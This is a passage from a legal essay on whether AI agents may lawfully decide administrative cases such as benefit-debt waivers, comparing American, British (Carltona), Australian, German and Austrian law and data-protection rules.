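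Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, ask whether automation weakens the case for having agencies at all. On the usual account, Congress delegates power to agencies because they have the expertise and flexibility to deal with a complicated world. If an agency uses a system that its own staff don't understand and that leaves little room for discretion, it gives up the qualities that justified delegating power to it.

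Calo and Citron's main example comes from Arkansas. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services replaced nurses' assessments of disabled people's care needs with an algorithm from a software company, partly to save money. The system cut an amputee's home care because he had no "foot problems". By their account, it harmed nearly half of the recipients, some of whom spent hours alone without access to food, a toilet or medicine. Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked and had missed errors that the claimants' side found. A federal court stopped the state from using it.

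A current agent that read the amputee's medical file would probably notice the missing foot, so the example is less informative about what software can do now, but it still shows how an agency can lose the ability to check its software. Calo and Citron would not ban the technology, but they recommend that agencies choose tools that strengthen the reasons for giving agencies power. That would favour an agent that helped an official find the relevant bank statement over one that made the official unnecessary.

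Calo and Citron's argument is about legitimacy, and courts have not made it a rule. No constitutional doctrine requires an agency to remain expert, and the D.C. Circuit ignored the FCC's appeal to the states' expertise. In *Slaughter*, the majority based accountability on the president's control and was sceptical of government by independent experts. An AI agent that the president fully controlled but nobody in the department understood could satisfy that majority and still fail Calo and Citron's test.

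### A proposed fourth settlement

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) tries to reconcile expertise with control. He describes a "capability-accountability trap" in which government needs complex expertise to deal with new technology, but that complexity makes its decisions hard for courts, Congress and the public to oversee. American law has settled this tension three times, through the expert commissions that followed the railways, the procedural statute of 1946, and courts' deference to agencies on complex science. Each settlement added procedures. A recent revision of one air pollution limit, which changed a single number, took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page explanation.

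Caputo reads *Slaughter* and other recent rulings as attempts to make government "scrutable" again by moving decisions to institutions that people can identify and understand. They do so, Caputo argues, at the expense of capability. Meanwhile federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo thinks AI could ease the trap if it also helped courts and citizens search large records and test the assumptions behind a decision, and proposes three changes to the law:

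- a dossier for each AI system, which would put its purpose, test results, monitoring and versions into the official record;
- a trigger that treats some model updates as changes to the rule the system applies, so that the agency must follow a new procedure;
- "deference to audit", under which courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy.

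The trigger would cover supplier updates that change who gets a waiver, which existing doctrines mostly miss. Deciding which updates matter is the difficult part. A new version might leave the overall waiver rate unchanged while refusing far more people who care for disabled relatives, so the department would have to test for shifts between groups as well as in the overall rate.

Deference to audit has a more basic limit, since an audit can show that the system is generally sound but not that it decided the claimant's own case correctly. The same is true of the tests a German authority might run on old files. Caputo distinguishes understanding a decision from knowing who is responsible for it, and a dossier signed by a named official would identify someone to blame for the system but might still not explain why the claimant was refused.

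### The hardship case in a federal agency

Suppose a federal statute lets "the Secretary" waive repayment in cases of undue hardship. Variant A meets every requirement because Congress has supplied an intelligible principle, the agent only advises, and the official is a subordinate who may decide for the Secretary and who considers the evidence.

In variant B, the official's approval probably defeats a claim that a private supplier governs the claimant, since the Supreme Court does not ask how freely an agency approves. The claimant would do better to argue that the department has handed the decision to an outsider and called it advice. She would have to persuade a court that the supplier, through the model, effectively decides what counts as "undue." That argument would probably fail if the department wrote detailed instructions and tested the model itself. Her claim under *Morgan* would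 depend on whether the statute gave her a right to a hearing.

Variant C lacks even the formal approval that the court relied on in *Consumers' Research*. The department would have to persuade a court that the agent is the department's own equipment, and therefore that no private party is deciding anything. It should also give a Senate-confirmed official the power to reverse individual decisions and ensure that appeals reach a person promptly. American courts have no general rule against fully automated decisions, so an agent that met these conditions might withstand challenge on all four questions.

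The statute could still stop it. The real Social Security Act contains a waiver similar to the invented one, which bars the government from recovering an overpayment from a person who was not at fault if recovery would defeat the programme's purpose or be "against equity and good conscience". In *Califano v. Yamasaki* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people who ask for this waiver must have the chance of an oral hearing before recovery begins. The court could not see how anyone could judge fault and fairness without personal contact between the recipient and the person who decides. It was interpreting the statute, so Congress could change the result. Until Congress does, the government could perhaps let an agent grant such waivers from the file alone, but it could not let an agent refuse a claimant and begin deductions before she had the chance to speak to the person deciding her case.

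## Ministerial responsibility and the Carltona principle

American courts ask separate questions about delegation and appointment. Courts in Britain, and in countries such as Australia and New Zealand that adopted its system of government, mostly start from one person, the minister. In these Westminster systems, ministers normally sit in parliament. The statute lets "the minister" waive the claimant's debt, but an official makes the decision, and the courts have had to explain why that is lawful.

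### What a minister answers for

Ministerial responsibility is a convention that politicians treat as binding but no court enforces. Members of parliament question ministers in the chamber, and parliamentary committees take evidence from ministers and from officials, who speak on their minister's behalf. Under Britain's Ministerial Code, a minister who knowingly misleads parliament should offer to resign.

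Ministers rarely resign over their officials' mistakes. Sir Thomas Dugdale, the British agriculture minister, did so in 1954, after his officials mishandled a family's attempt to recover farmland at Crichel Down in Dorset that the state had taken for bombing practice. In the debate that followed, the home secretary set out ministers' duties. They must defend an official who carried out their orders or policy, and they must accept responsibility for an official's minor mistake and correct it. They need not defend serious misconduct that they knew nothing about, but they must still tell parliament what happened.

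Suppose an AI agent reads "undue" too narrowly for a year. The department's instructions and the supplier's training both influenced how it read the word, so it is hard to say whether it was carrying out the minister's policy or making a mistake. The minister must explain this to parliament either way, and the quality of the explanation depends on whether someone in the department can find out what went wrong.

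### An official's decision as the minister's own

The leading case dates from the Second World War, when regulations allowed the Commissioners of Works to requisition property. A civil servant in the ministry decided to take over a factory owned by a company called Carltona, which argued that a commissioner should have made the decision personally. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument in 1943. In a passage that Kerr (2020) quotes in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)*, Lord Greene explained that ministers' functions are "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them". He also gave the constitutional reason that the minister must answer to parliament for what officials do with the minister's authority, including for giving an important matter to someone too junior to handle it.

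The Carltona principle therefore attributes an official's decision to the minister. In a 1968 judgment quoted in Daly's *Escape from Carltona?* (2020), the court described this as "not strictly a matter of delegation", because the official acts as the minister. The minister keeps the power throughout, does not have to sign anything for officials to use it, and can take back any case. A claimant who goes to court challenges the decision as the minister's, even though an official made it.

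Antonia Romeo, Britain's cabinet secretary and head of its civil service, restated the principle in a lecture at the London School of Economics in November 2026. In *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, Romeo (2026) says the core principle under which the service operates is that there is "no distinction between the decisions of officials and Ministers", and that civil servants have no legal personality separate from the minister's. This only superficially resembles an AI agent's lack of legal personality, because civil servants are legal persons who act for the minister while at work and can be asked afterwards what they did and why.

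Ministers are fairly free to choose which official acts for them. In a 1990 case about deportation notices, the House of Lords accepted two immigration inspectors with 22 and 24 years' experience as senior enough to act for the home secretary. According to Casale's *Around the Black Box* (2021), a later court derived a general rule from this case that an official's seniority should suit the power. Another judgment left the choice of official to the person who holds the power, unless the choice is irrational.

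### Powers that need a particular decision-maker

Some statutes displace the principle. One reason is that a rule may exist to protect people from the officials who would otherwise apply it. Under the English prison rules, a governor could put a prisoner in solitary confinement, but needed the authority of the Secretary of State, the government minister, to keep him there for more than 72 hours. Reed (2015), in *R v Secretary of State for Justice*, describes how Kamel Bourgass, who was serving a life sentence for murdering a police officer, spent almost eight months in segregation in 2010, locked in his cell for 23 hours a day. Senior officers at the prison renewed the authority, usually every fortnight. They repeatedly cited an investigation into an assault, even after the police had told the prison that Bourgass was not a suspect.

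The Supreme Court held the segregation unlawful. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2015) explains that the rule was meant to protect prisoners against excessive segregation by local management, which it could do only if officials from outside the prison considered each case. The court did not think the rule could sensibly allow a governor "to give authority to himself" (quoted in *Bourgass and Another, Regina (on The Application of) v Secretary of State*). The government then changed the rules so that governors could authorise segregation beyond 72 hours but needed the Secretary of State's leave beyond 42 days, according to Parallel Parliament's *Prison and Young Offender Institution (amendment) Rules 2015 Debate* (2015).

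The same reasoning would apply if a statute let a claimant ask the minister to reconsider a refusal. If the department ran the claimant's file through the same AI agent again, it would be doing much the same as the prison did. An agent from a different supplier would be more independent, but it would probably work from the same departmental instructions.

*Adams* (2020) depended on the wording of a rule and the seriousness of the power it granted. A 1972 order allowed the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland to detain terrorist suspects without trial. A junior minister signed the detention order for Gerry Adams, later a prominent Sinn Féin politician, and there was no evidence that the Secretary of State, William Whitelaw, had considered the case. Adams twice tried to escape and was convicted for it. In 2009 he learned that a government lawyer had advised in 1974 that a court would probably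 require the Secretary of State to consider such cases personally. The Supreme Court agreed that personal consideration was required and quashed the convictions.

Lord Kerr, who gave the judgment, examined the legislation's framework and language and how serious the power's consequences were. The 1972 order let junior ministers sign a detention order, but only the Secretary of State could make one. The power could also deprive a person of liberty indefinitely. Making the decisions personally would not have overwhelmed the minister, since Merlyn Rees, who became Secretary of State in March 1974, considered every detention order himself.

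Parliament passed two sections of a 2023 act to reverse the ruling retrospectively, according to *Misjudging Parliaments reversal of the Supreme Courts judgment in R v Adams*, a paper from Policy Exchange, a think tank that criticises the ruling. Ministers were still dealing with the matter in November 2025, when Benn (2025) summarised it for parliament in *Northern Ireland Troubles Bill*. Whatever becomes of those sections, the dispute shows that parliament partly controls attribution. A legislature that can restore attribution for junior ministers could try to extend it to software.

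In *Davis* (2023), which Daly discusses in *Personal Ministerial Powers, Delegation and Soft Law*, the Australian High Court considered a power that the immigration minister must exercise personally. The Migration Act allows the minister to replace a tribunal's decision with one more favourable to the migrant, but imposes no duty to consider any request. Ministerial guidelines required officials to close requests that showed no unique or exceptional circumstances, so two migrants' requests never reached the minister.

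The court held that the arrangement broke the statute because officials were judging whether the public interest called for intervention. The statute reserved that judgement for the minister, whether the answer was yes or no. The minister could still have told officials to sort requests by objective criteria. One judge dissented and considered the guidelines a sensible way to handle the requests.

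*Davis* bears directly on proposals to let AI agents sort cases and pass only the difficult ones to people. If a power is personal to the minister, an agent could set aside requests that arrive on the wrong form, but it could not decide which requests are exceptional, because it would then be deciding the outcome of every request it held back. Most powers, including the one to waive the claimant's debt, are not personal to the minister. But the case illustrates how sorting can amount to deciding when both use the same criteria.

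### Whether software can count as the minister

No British court has ruled on whether Carltona covers an AI agent. Lord Sales, a justice of the Supreme Court, considered the question in a lecture to government lawyers in November 2025. Sales (2025) says in *AI and Public Law* that it "cannot be assumed" that authority which extends from a minister to an official also extends to an automated system, or that a statutory power to delegate to a person allows a department to "delegate" to a machine. Legislators have often not thought about automation, even when drafting recent statutes, and a minister could use it to escape responsibility. A public body should therefore first ask whether it has the legal power to make decisions in this way. Sales thinks that power may be easy to establish where software assists an official who actively decides, but is more doubtful where no official takes part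 in individual cases.

A lecture does not bind any court, and Sales left the question open. The answer may depend on what kind of principle Carltona is. Daly regards it as recognising the constitutional reality that civil servants are the minister unless a statute requires a personal decision. On that account the principle does not cover software, which is not a civil servant. Lord Kerr's approach in *Adams* gives more weight to what parliament intended in each statute, so a court could in theory find that a statute permits an agent to act for the minister. Judges also read British statutes as "always speaking", which allows old words to apply to new technology. But a court would need some sign that parliament accepted a machine choosing outcomes, and the words "the minister may" are hardly such a sign.

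The courts' reasons for accepting particular stand-ins also matter. In 1990 the home secretary had 274 mandatory life sentences to consider. The Court of Appeal later held that he could leave decisions on the minimum term to junior ministers because they too held office in the department by appointment from the Crown, had the same advice from officials, and were answerable to parliament. An AI agent can read the same advice, but it holds no office and cannot answer to parliament. Lord Greene's practical argument from workload applies to an AI agent at least as well as to any official, but if that argument were enough, a department with too many files could use anything able to process them.

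Casale proposes using the limits of the Carltona principle to restrict public bodies' use of machine learning. Judges reviewing a decision normally examine how the decision-maker reasoned, which they cannot do if nobody can trace the model's reasoning. Casale would have them ask instead whether the public body was entitled to let the model decide. Under Carltona, responsibility stays with the minister, an arrangement Casale calls "devolution". This fits software better than the ordinary law on delegation, which requires a delegate who can take on legal responsibility. A court would then consider how serious the decision was, how much accountability the decision-maker had kept, and whether the technology was capable enough, much as it might ask whether an official was senior enough. It might allow a model to make minor decisions but not to score people's risk of reoffending.

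Casale also cites cases in which a public body had to decide a preliminary question itself because its duty or power depended on the answer. In one, a body with a duty to accommodate Romani people could not let others decide whether the applicants were Romani. The minister may waive a debt only if recovery would cause undue hardship, so by the same reasoning an official could not sign waivers and refusals while leaving the finding of hardship to the agent.

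This strategy has a drawback for claimants. Carltona is a permission, so a claimant who relies on its limits concedes that software may act as the minister within them. The courts have also set those limits generously, letting officials issue deportation notices and junior ministers fix minimum terms for murderers, so a dispute over an overpaid benefit might not be serious enough to fall outside them. The claimant would do better to start where Sales does and make the department show its legal authority. Casale's factors could then help a court decide whether a statute that mentions automation only vaguely allows a particular use of it.

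Part of Casale's argument also reflects the technology of 2021. Casale assumes that models cannot express reasons, and concludes that until they can, an official would in effect have to reach a separate decision. Agents can now write coherent reasons, but those reasons may not be what produced the outcome, so Casale's worry about untraceable reasoning still applies.

### Deciding by choosing the system

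A department could avoid the argument about Carltona by saying that the minister or a senior official makes the decision when they choose the system, set its instructions and accept its results in advance. The agent would then not be standing in for anyone. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr's comparison between algorithms and measuring instruments supports this view, as do two English cases.

The first case concerned the breath test for drivers. The home secretary had to approve the type of device the police used, and in 1968 the Court of Appeal held that an official could do so on the home secretary's behalf. A reading from an approved device could then lead to the arrest of a driver nobody in the Home Office had heard of. In the second case, from 2005, the London borough of Ealing complained that the Audit Commission had incorporated another inspectorate's social care scores into its own grades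 for councils. The Court of Appeal held that this was not improper delegation, because the commission must have been content with the inspectorate's weightings and had adopted them.

The Ealing case is the better precedent because the scores involved judgement as well as measurement. But Casale notes that the scoring system was "transparent and objective", so the commission could know what it was adopting. A department that adopts an agent's future decisions cannot know this, and the German argument that an agent is only an instrument has the same weakness. The breath test's weakness as a precedent is that Parliament had provided for a device and told the home secretary to approve it, whereas the waiver statute mentions only the minister.

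Lord Greene's remark about junior officials can support either side. If ministers answer to parliament for choosing an unsuitable official, they can answer for choosing an unsuitable agent. But a minister who appoints a bad official does not personally make that official's decisions. The law attributes them to the minister through Carltona, so the department would still need to show that Carltona or a statute also attributes the agent's decisions to the minister.

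### Closed minds and borrowed decisions

Even when the right person decides, a decision is unlawful if that person has fettered their discretion, meaning they treated a policy as if it left them no choice. In the main authority, a British ministry could give grants for industrial equipment but refused to pay for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal in 1970. A public body that handles many applications may adopt a policy so precise that it resembles a rule, as long as it stays willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

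Sales worries that automated systems apply rigid criteria and may be unsuitable where cases need individual consideration. He suggests that the rule against fettering discretion may limit AI to assisting officials, for example by flagging files that need a closer look. He adds that AI is currently poorly suited to evaluative judgements, such as whether someone is "of good character".

That description suits a fixed program or a statistical score better than an agent, which can take account of the claimant's need for a carer's room even though no rule mentions carers. It may consider individual circumstances better than a tired official with a checklist. The department might still fetter the agent's discretion by instructing it never to waive more than £2,000, which would be as unlawful as giving an official the same order. Training might also fetter it by leaving the model with a strong tendency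 to side with the creditor. Because no minister chose this tendency as a policy, none has considered when to depart from it.

Consistency also has value, and Sales acknowledges that courts increasingly recognise this. The Supreme Court has held that people are sometimes entitled to have their applications decided under the government's published policy. An agent could help a department keep to its policy across thousands of files. But a public body may not pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases.

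The rule against acting under dictation forbids decision-makers from letting someone else decide for them. In *Lavender* (1970), a company wanted to extract minerals from farmland. The housing minister refused planning permission because his policy was to refuse it for such land if the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had not made the decision "for which Parliament made him responsible". The refusal was unlawful even though the agriculture minister was also accountable to Parliament and knew about farmland. A policy of always following an AI agent would therefore be difficult to defend, because the agent's expertise is open to question and it is accountable to nobody.

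Officials are allowed to take advice and to follow it nearly every time. Sales suggests that a decision made with an automated system could be lawful if the human decision-maker can show meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the outcome, and has considered all the relevant data. Casale doubts that someone would breach the rule against dictation if they had personally considered some element of the model's work, for instance by helping to set its goals. A department that wrote careful instructions for its agent might therefore defeat a challenge on this ground even if its officials rarely disagreed with the agent's drafts.

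### A tax letter without a decision

The Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) raised the more basic question of whether output that nobody has thought about is a decision at all. Mr Pintarich owed income tax and a large amount of interest, and had asked the tax office to waive the interest. An officer keyed details into a computer system, which produced a template letter saying that the office would accept about A$839,000 by the end of January 2015, and that this figure included the interest. He paid on time. The office later told him that he still owed interest, because the letter had been sent in error and nobody had yet decided on his request.

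Two of the three judges on the Federal Court's appeal bench agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision needs two elements, which Casale describes as a mental element and an objective manifestation. The letter was an objective manifestation, since any reader would have read it as agreeing to waive the interest. But the officer had not gone through a mental process of reaching a conclusion about the interest, so no decision had been made. The majority thought the facts unusual and did not expect the ruling to have wide effects.

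Justice Duncan Kerr (not the Lord Kerr of the *Adams* case) dissented. He argued that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with how governments work, and that automated systems were already producing outcomes without the human reasoning that courts had taken for granted. He also thought it would undermine basic principles of administrative law if an authority could send someone an apparent decision and later disown it because of what an official had or had not been thinking.

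The majority's test upholds the idea that public power needs a human mind behind it, but in this case it let the government go back on its own letter. Applied to an AI agent, the test could harm or help a claimant. If the agent writes to say that her debt has been waived, the department could later deny that anyone had decided this. If the agent refuses the waiver, she could argue that her application is still undecided and ask a court to order the minister to decide it.

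Justice Kerr's approach would hold the department to the agent's letters, which is fairer to people who rely on them, but it also makes it easier to treat the agent as a decision-maker. A court could, however, accept that a letter is a decision that people can challenge or hold the department to, and still find that the department had no power to let a machine decide. Casale notes that British law does not require a mental element, and that British courts usually review the final outcome. Sales nonetheless expects them to have to consider whether an automated system's output is a "decision" under the relevant statute. Some Australian and British statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as an official's decision.

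### Reviews of the law and of the civil service

Sales would prefer parliament to say where automation is appropriate, but notes that parliamentary time is short, so the courts will have to develop the law case by case. In September 2025 the Law Commission for England and Wales, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, included automated decision-making by public bodies in its new programme of projects.

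Romeo is leading a review of the whole civil service. Dunton (2026) reports in *Cabinet Office sets out terms of reference for civil service review* that it will consider AI and technology, "accountabilities and reporting lines", and the service's statutory basis. Its report is due before the summer of 2027. The terms of reference describe AI as a means of improving delivery and list accountability as a separate subject, but the two are hard to separate under Carltona. If agents take over work that officials used to do in the minister's name, the reviewers will have to say whose decisions the results are, or leave the question to the courts.

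### The hardship case in a Westminster department

In variant A, the official's decision counts as the minister's under the Carltona principle, and the agent has only given advice. The official must be senior enough for the task, a requirement that is easy to meet when the debt is modest, and must be willing to depart from both the agent's draft and the department's guidelines.

Carltona also covers the official in variant B, so the claimant would have to challenge how the official decides. She could argue that the agent dictated the result, or that the official ignored relevant facts by not opening the file. The official spends only eighteen seconds on each case, so the department would find it hard to show meaningful oversight or that the official considered all the relevant data. Its best answer would be that officials can and sometimes do reject drafts, which the housing minister in *Lavender*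 had in effect promised not to do.

Her case would be hard to prove. Claimants normally have three months at most to begin a judicial review, the court procedure for challenging official decisions, and judges in such cases seldom order the disclosure of documents or hear witnesses. They rely on the public body's duty to explain the relevant facts candidly. Sales suggests applying that duty before the claim begins if an automated system made the decision, and extending the time limit if the system is opaque. If there are signs of a wider fault, the authority might have to explain how the system works overall. Under those rules, the department would have to disclose at an early stage how fast its officials approve drafts.

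Variant C is probably unlawful unless a statute authorises it, because no official acts as the minister and nothing in the waiver statute suggests that parliament wanted software to do so. The statute also requires discretion in one of the areas, welfare and social housing, where Sales suggests human decision-makers may be especially important. He describes them as "safety-valves" who can produce a fair result in an unusual case. Officials who check only samples would miss most such cases.

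A ruling against variant C would affect far more people than the claimant. The department might have refused thousands of waivers in the same way, many of them too long ago to challenge now. Sales expects that courts may need to devise orders that do justice to the claimant without forcing the government to scrap a generally effective system, and that give the government time to fix it. Under such an order, the claimant could get a new decision from an official while the agent, for a time, kept deciding other people's cases.

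## Statutes that authorise decisions by machine

Parliament could remove the main Westminster objection to variant C by passing a statute that lets a computer decide hardship waivers. No higher law would stop the British parliament from doing so. In Germany, an ordinary statute would not help if Article 20(2) of the Basic Law requires a human office-holder at the end of the chain of legitimation. The American Congress would still have to respect the Appointments Clause. Within such limits, legislatures have tried three techniques. Some allow automation only where a decision needs no judgement, some treat a computer's output as the minister's own decision, and others allow automation more widely but give the people affected protections.

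### Automation where nothing is left to judge

Since 2017, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue an administrative act (a binding decision on an individual case) entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has a margin of assessment when the courts let it make the final decision on whether a vague term applies, as they largely do with examination marks.

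The legislature enacted section 35a for two main reasons. Lawyers had doubted whether output that no official had willed could be an administrative act, and the section settles that it can. The legislature also wanted to keep automation out of unsuitable procedures, because it believed that exercising discretion requires a person to form a view of the individual case.

The word "may" in the waiver statute therefore rules out variant C under section 35a. The word "undue" might still allow it, because German courts normally review vague terms in full, and a vague term does not necessarily give the authority a margin of assessment. If the statute obliged the minister to waive every debt whose recovery would cause undue hardship, the wording of section 35a would apparently allow a machine to decide, even though someone would still have to judge how much rent is too much. A court could read the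 section more strictly in light of its purpose. The "legal provision" that permits automation can also be a regulation or a municipal by-law, so parliament need not have considered the particular use.

Most German benefits offices follow a different code, the Social Code. Section 31a of its tenth book doesn't mention discretion. It allows fully automated decisions unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case, and it requires the authority to consider relevant facts that the claimant raises and the automatic procedure would miss. If a claimant writes that her spare room is for her disabled child's carer, the authority must consider that, but a claimant who doesn't know that the room matters may not mention it.

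The federal government is preparing a bill to revise the Administrative Procedure Act and aimed to put it to the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026. Two of the measures that the Bundesregierung (2026) describes would treat permits as granted, or paperwork as complete, under certain conditions, but neither would change section 35a. The bill is also meant to carry out other parts of *Die Föderale Modernisierungsagenda* (2026), a programme agreed by the federal and state governments, so it could still amend that section.

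German law already treats some permits as granted when an authority misses its deadline, so a legislature can create a binding outcome without anyone deciding the case. The legislature knows that outcome because it has chosen it for every applicant, whereas it cannot know in advance how a learned model will decide a hardship case.

### Output that counts as the minister's decision

Australia's Migration Act is more direct. Section 495A lets the immigration minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions "under the Minister's control", and treats those decisions as the minister's own. Section 6A of the country's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 contains a similar rule for benefits. In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows either an official or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" to make the secretary of state's benefit decisions.

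These provisions do for software roughly what the Carltona principle does for officials. A claimant can challenge the result as the minister's decision, and the department would find it harder to argue, as the Australian tax office did in *Pintarich*, that nobody had made a decision. Neither the Australian nor the British wording excludes discretionary decisions. If the invented waiver power belonged to one of the benefit statutes that section 2 covers, variant C might already have legal authority in Britain.

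A court would still have to decide whether wording written for the programs of the 1990s covers an AI agent. The word "computer" is broad enough, but the conditions attached to it are harder to meet. An official responsible for a benefits program in 1998 could find out what rule it applied, whereas an official responsible for an agent can restrict its access to files and switch it off without knowing how it will interpret "undue" in the next case. It is debatable whether that amounts to responsibility for the agent's operation. The Australian requirement of ministerial control is probably more demanding. A department would struggle to show that it controls a model that the supplier can replace without its permission.

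Attributing a decision to the minister also does not change its quality. A minister who is treated as having refused the waiver is also treated as having considered the relevant facts, or as having failed to. Section 495B of the Migration Act lets the minister substitute a decision more favourable to the applicant when the program was not working correctly. This limited remedy may not cover an agent that consistently undervalues the cost of care, because the agent may be working exactly as its supplier built it.

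Australia has such provisions in many statutes but no general rules for using them. In 2023 the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful scheme for recovering welfare debts, recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024, but the framework remains a plan. From 10 December 2026, a narrower change will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, to disclose in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs that use personal information.

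### European and British safeguards

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the Court of Justice treated this right as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or Union or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights and interests. A benefits department can seldom rely on a contract or on freely given consent, so it usually needs a law, and a lawmaker must therefore decide whether to allow variant C.

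Britain kept this rule when it left the Union but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026, the prohibition now applies mainly to decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive data, such as health information. With other data, an organisation may generally make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, but it must tell people about the decisions, let them respond to and contest them, and provide human intervention if they want it. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

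The claimant has similar rights under both sets of rules once she has received a decision. But Article 22 requires a lawmaker to have authorised the automated decision beforehand, while British data protection law no longer requires this for ordinary data. The British change lifts a restriction on processing data but doesn't give departments any new power to decide. If a minister's waiver statute doesn't let a machine decide, a data protection act doesn't supply that authority.

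In the hardship case, whether the stricter British rule applies may depend on the claimant's child. The claimant's rent and wages are ordinary data, but the child's disability is health data, so the stricter rule would apply to any decision based on it. An agent may discover the disability only after it has started reading the file, so the department would need a way to stop it at that point and pass the case to an official.

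### Austria's law of 2026

Austria has combined general permission with a longer list of conditions. Its General Administrative Procedure Act required an official to approve every written decision, even those a machine produced in bulk. A ministry draft of March 2026 proposed an exception, and the government sent a revised bill to parliament in June. The lower house passed it on 23 September, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). The upper house approved it on 8 October against the opposition parties' votes, according to APA-OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). Under the bill, the new rules apply from the day after their official publication.

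Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen*, the explanatory notes to the March draft, describe a 1987 precedent in which the Austrian Constitutional Court accepted "computer decisions". The court held that the constitution requires neither a signature nor an identifiable official who approved the decision. It doesn't even require that the decision be traceable to a particular person's thinking, which is close to the opposite of what the majority held in *Pintarich*. But the decision must belong to a named authority, which must actually have a "determining influence" on the automated process.

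In a 1980 judgment, the same court had described two ways a computer's output could express an authority's will. Either the competent official approved the printout, or the authority approved the program and the program left the staff operating it no room for choice. The judges were concerned about choices made by staff. An AI agent may leave staff no room for choice, but the model still selects among possible decisions.

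The drafters recognised this difficulty. They reasoned that if a system has fixed rules, an official can approve the program once, because it settles the outcome of each case in advance. But if a system learns from data, it is not always possible to trace or exactly predict its results, and factors outside the statute may influence them unnoticed. The drafters therefore wanted authorities to examine the training data, test the system before use and normally prevent it from changing its own methods. Adapting it to new law would require approving and testing it again.

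The government bill of June 2026, Parlament Österreich's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert*, turns much of this into a new section 18a:

- A regulation must name the types of case. The highest responsible authority, normally a ministry, issues it, and if it has not done so the authority that handles the cases may.
- The facts, the legal questions and the state of technology must make the type of case suitable for full automation.
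- The system must be sufficiently traceable, and a competent authority must have tested it and documented the test. Officials must be able to intervene, and they must keep checking that decisions are lawful.
- The authority must publish a list of the matters it decides this way, and each letter must disclose that the decision was fully automated.

The person affected can object within two weeks without giving reasons. The objection cancels the decision, whether or not it was lawful, and an official must make any new decision. Some legal commentators had argued that an ordinary appeal would satisfy Article 22 GDPR. The drafters chose this easier route instead because an appeal needs legal grounds, which do not include wanting a person to decide, and because the authority need not reconsider its decision before the appeal goes to court. Officials also still decide appeals within the administration,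 and the scheme does not cover the administrative courts.

For the claimant, this is a much better version of variant C. One line to the department cancels the refusal and sends her file to a person. But this protects her only if she uses it. According to the explanatory notes, a decision is void if no legal provision allowed automation for that type of case, whereas a decision from an untested system is unlawful but stands unless she objects. She has little way of knowing whether the department tested the system.

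### The objections to the Austrian law

The Vienna digital rights organisation epicenter.works accepted that authorities could automate low-risk mass procedures with clear rules. In its open letter to members of parliament, *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung, oder warum KI-Bescheide klare Grenzen brauchen* (2026), it objected that the bill treated language models in much the same way. Weeks earlier, the government's AI assistant, "ida", had described the serving vice-chancellor as a former member of the government and invented a federal minister.

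The organisation also relied on error rates of 17% to 33% in specialised legal systems, from a Stanford study of research tools available in 2024. Current models are considerably better, so those figures are weak evidence of how a system adopted now would perform. The ida incident is more recent, but it involved a chatbot answering general questions, not a tested system working from a case file. *AVG-Novelle*, epicenter.works' summary of its criticisms, makes the stronger point that the bill requires a test phase but sets no pass mark, an objection that doesn't depend on any particular error rate. Under the bill's text, an authority that found its agent wrong in one case out of twenty could document the result and start using the agent.

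The same gap affects the phrase "determining influence", which the court developed for systems with fixed rules. epicenter.works argues that traceability, testing, intervention and checks are standard precautions for any government software and don't establish that the authority determines the result. The explanatory notes partly support this. The drafters considered a learning system sufficiently traceable if the authority had enough information to make a well-founded forecast of its results, and they said a stricter standard would make such systems practically unusable. But an authority can forecast how many waivers an agent will refuse without choosing which claimants are refused.

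Other criticisms concern who bears the risk. The March draft would have let people refuse automated treatment at the start of a procedure, but the June bill dropped that right. epicenter.works objected, although Kneidinger and Lohninger (2026), writing for the organisation in *KI in der Verwaltung, Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz, Verwaltungsstrafgesetz, Änderung (89/ME)*, had doubted the right's value. They expected many people to waive it because a human decision would take longer. The right to object afterwards has the same weakness.

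Under the bill, an authority has two months to cancel or change an automated decision on its own initiative, without having to show that the decision was unlawful. The drafters had described such a power as an emergency brake for an error that affects many cases at once, when nobody could review each one quickly. The precaution is sensible, but a claimant whose debt the agent has waived cannot rely on that decision for two months. The authority must preserve acquired rights as far as possible, and an official must make any new decision.

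ÖRAK, the Austrian bar association, objected that the draft attributed decisions only to "the authority". It argued that a person must bear final responsibility for a decision, even if no person has to approve it.

### What a broad statute leaves undecided

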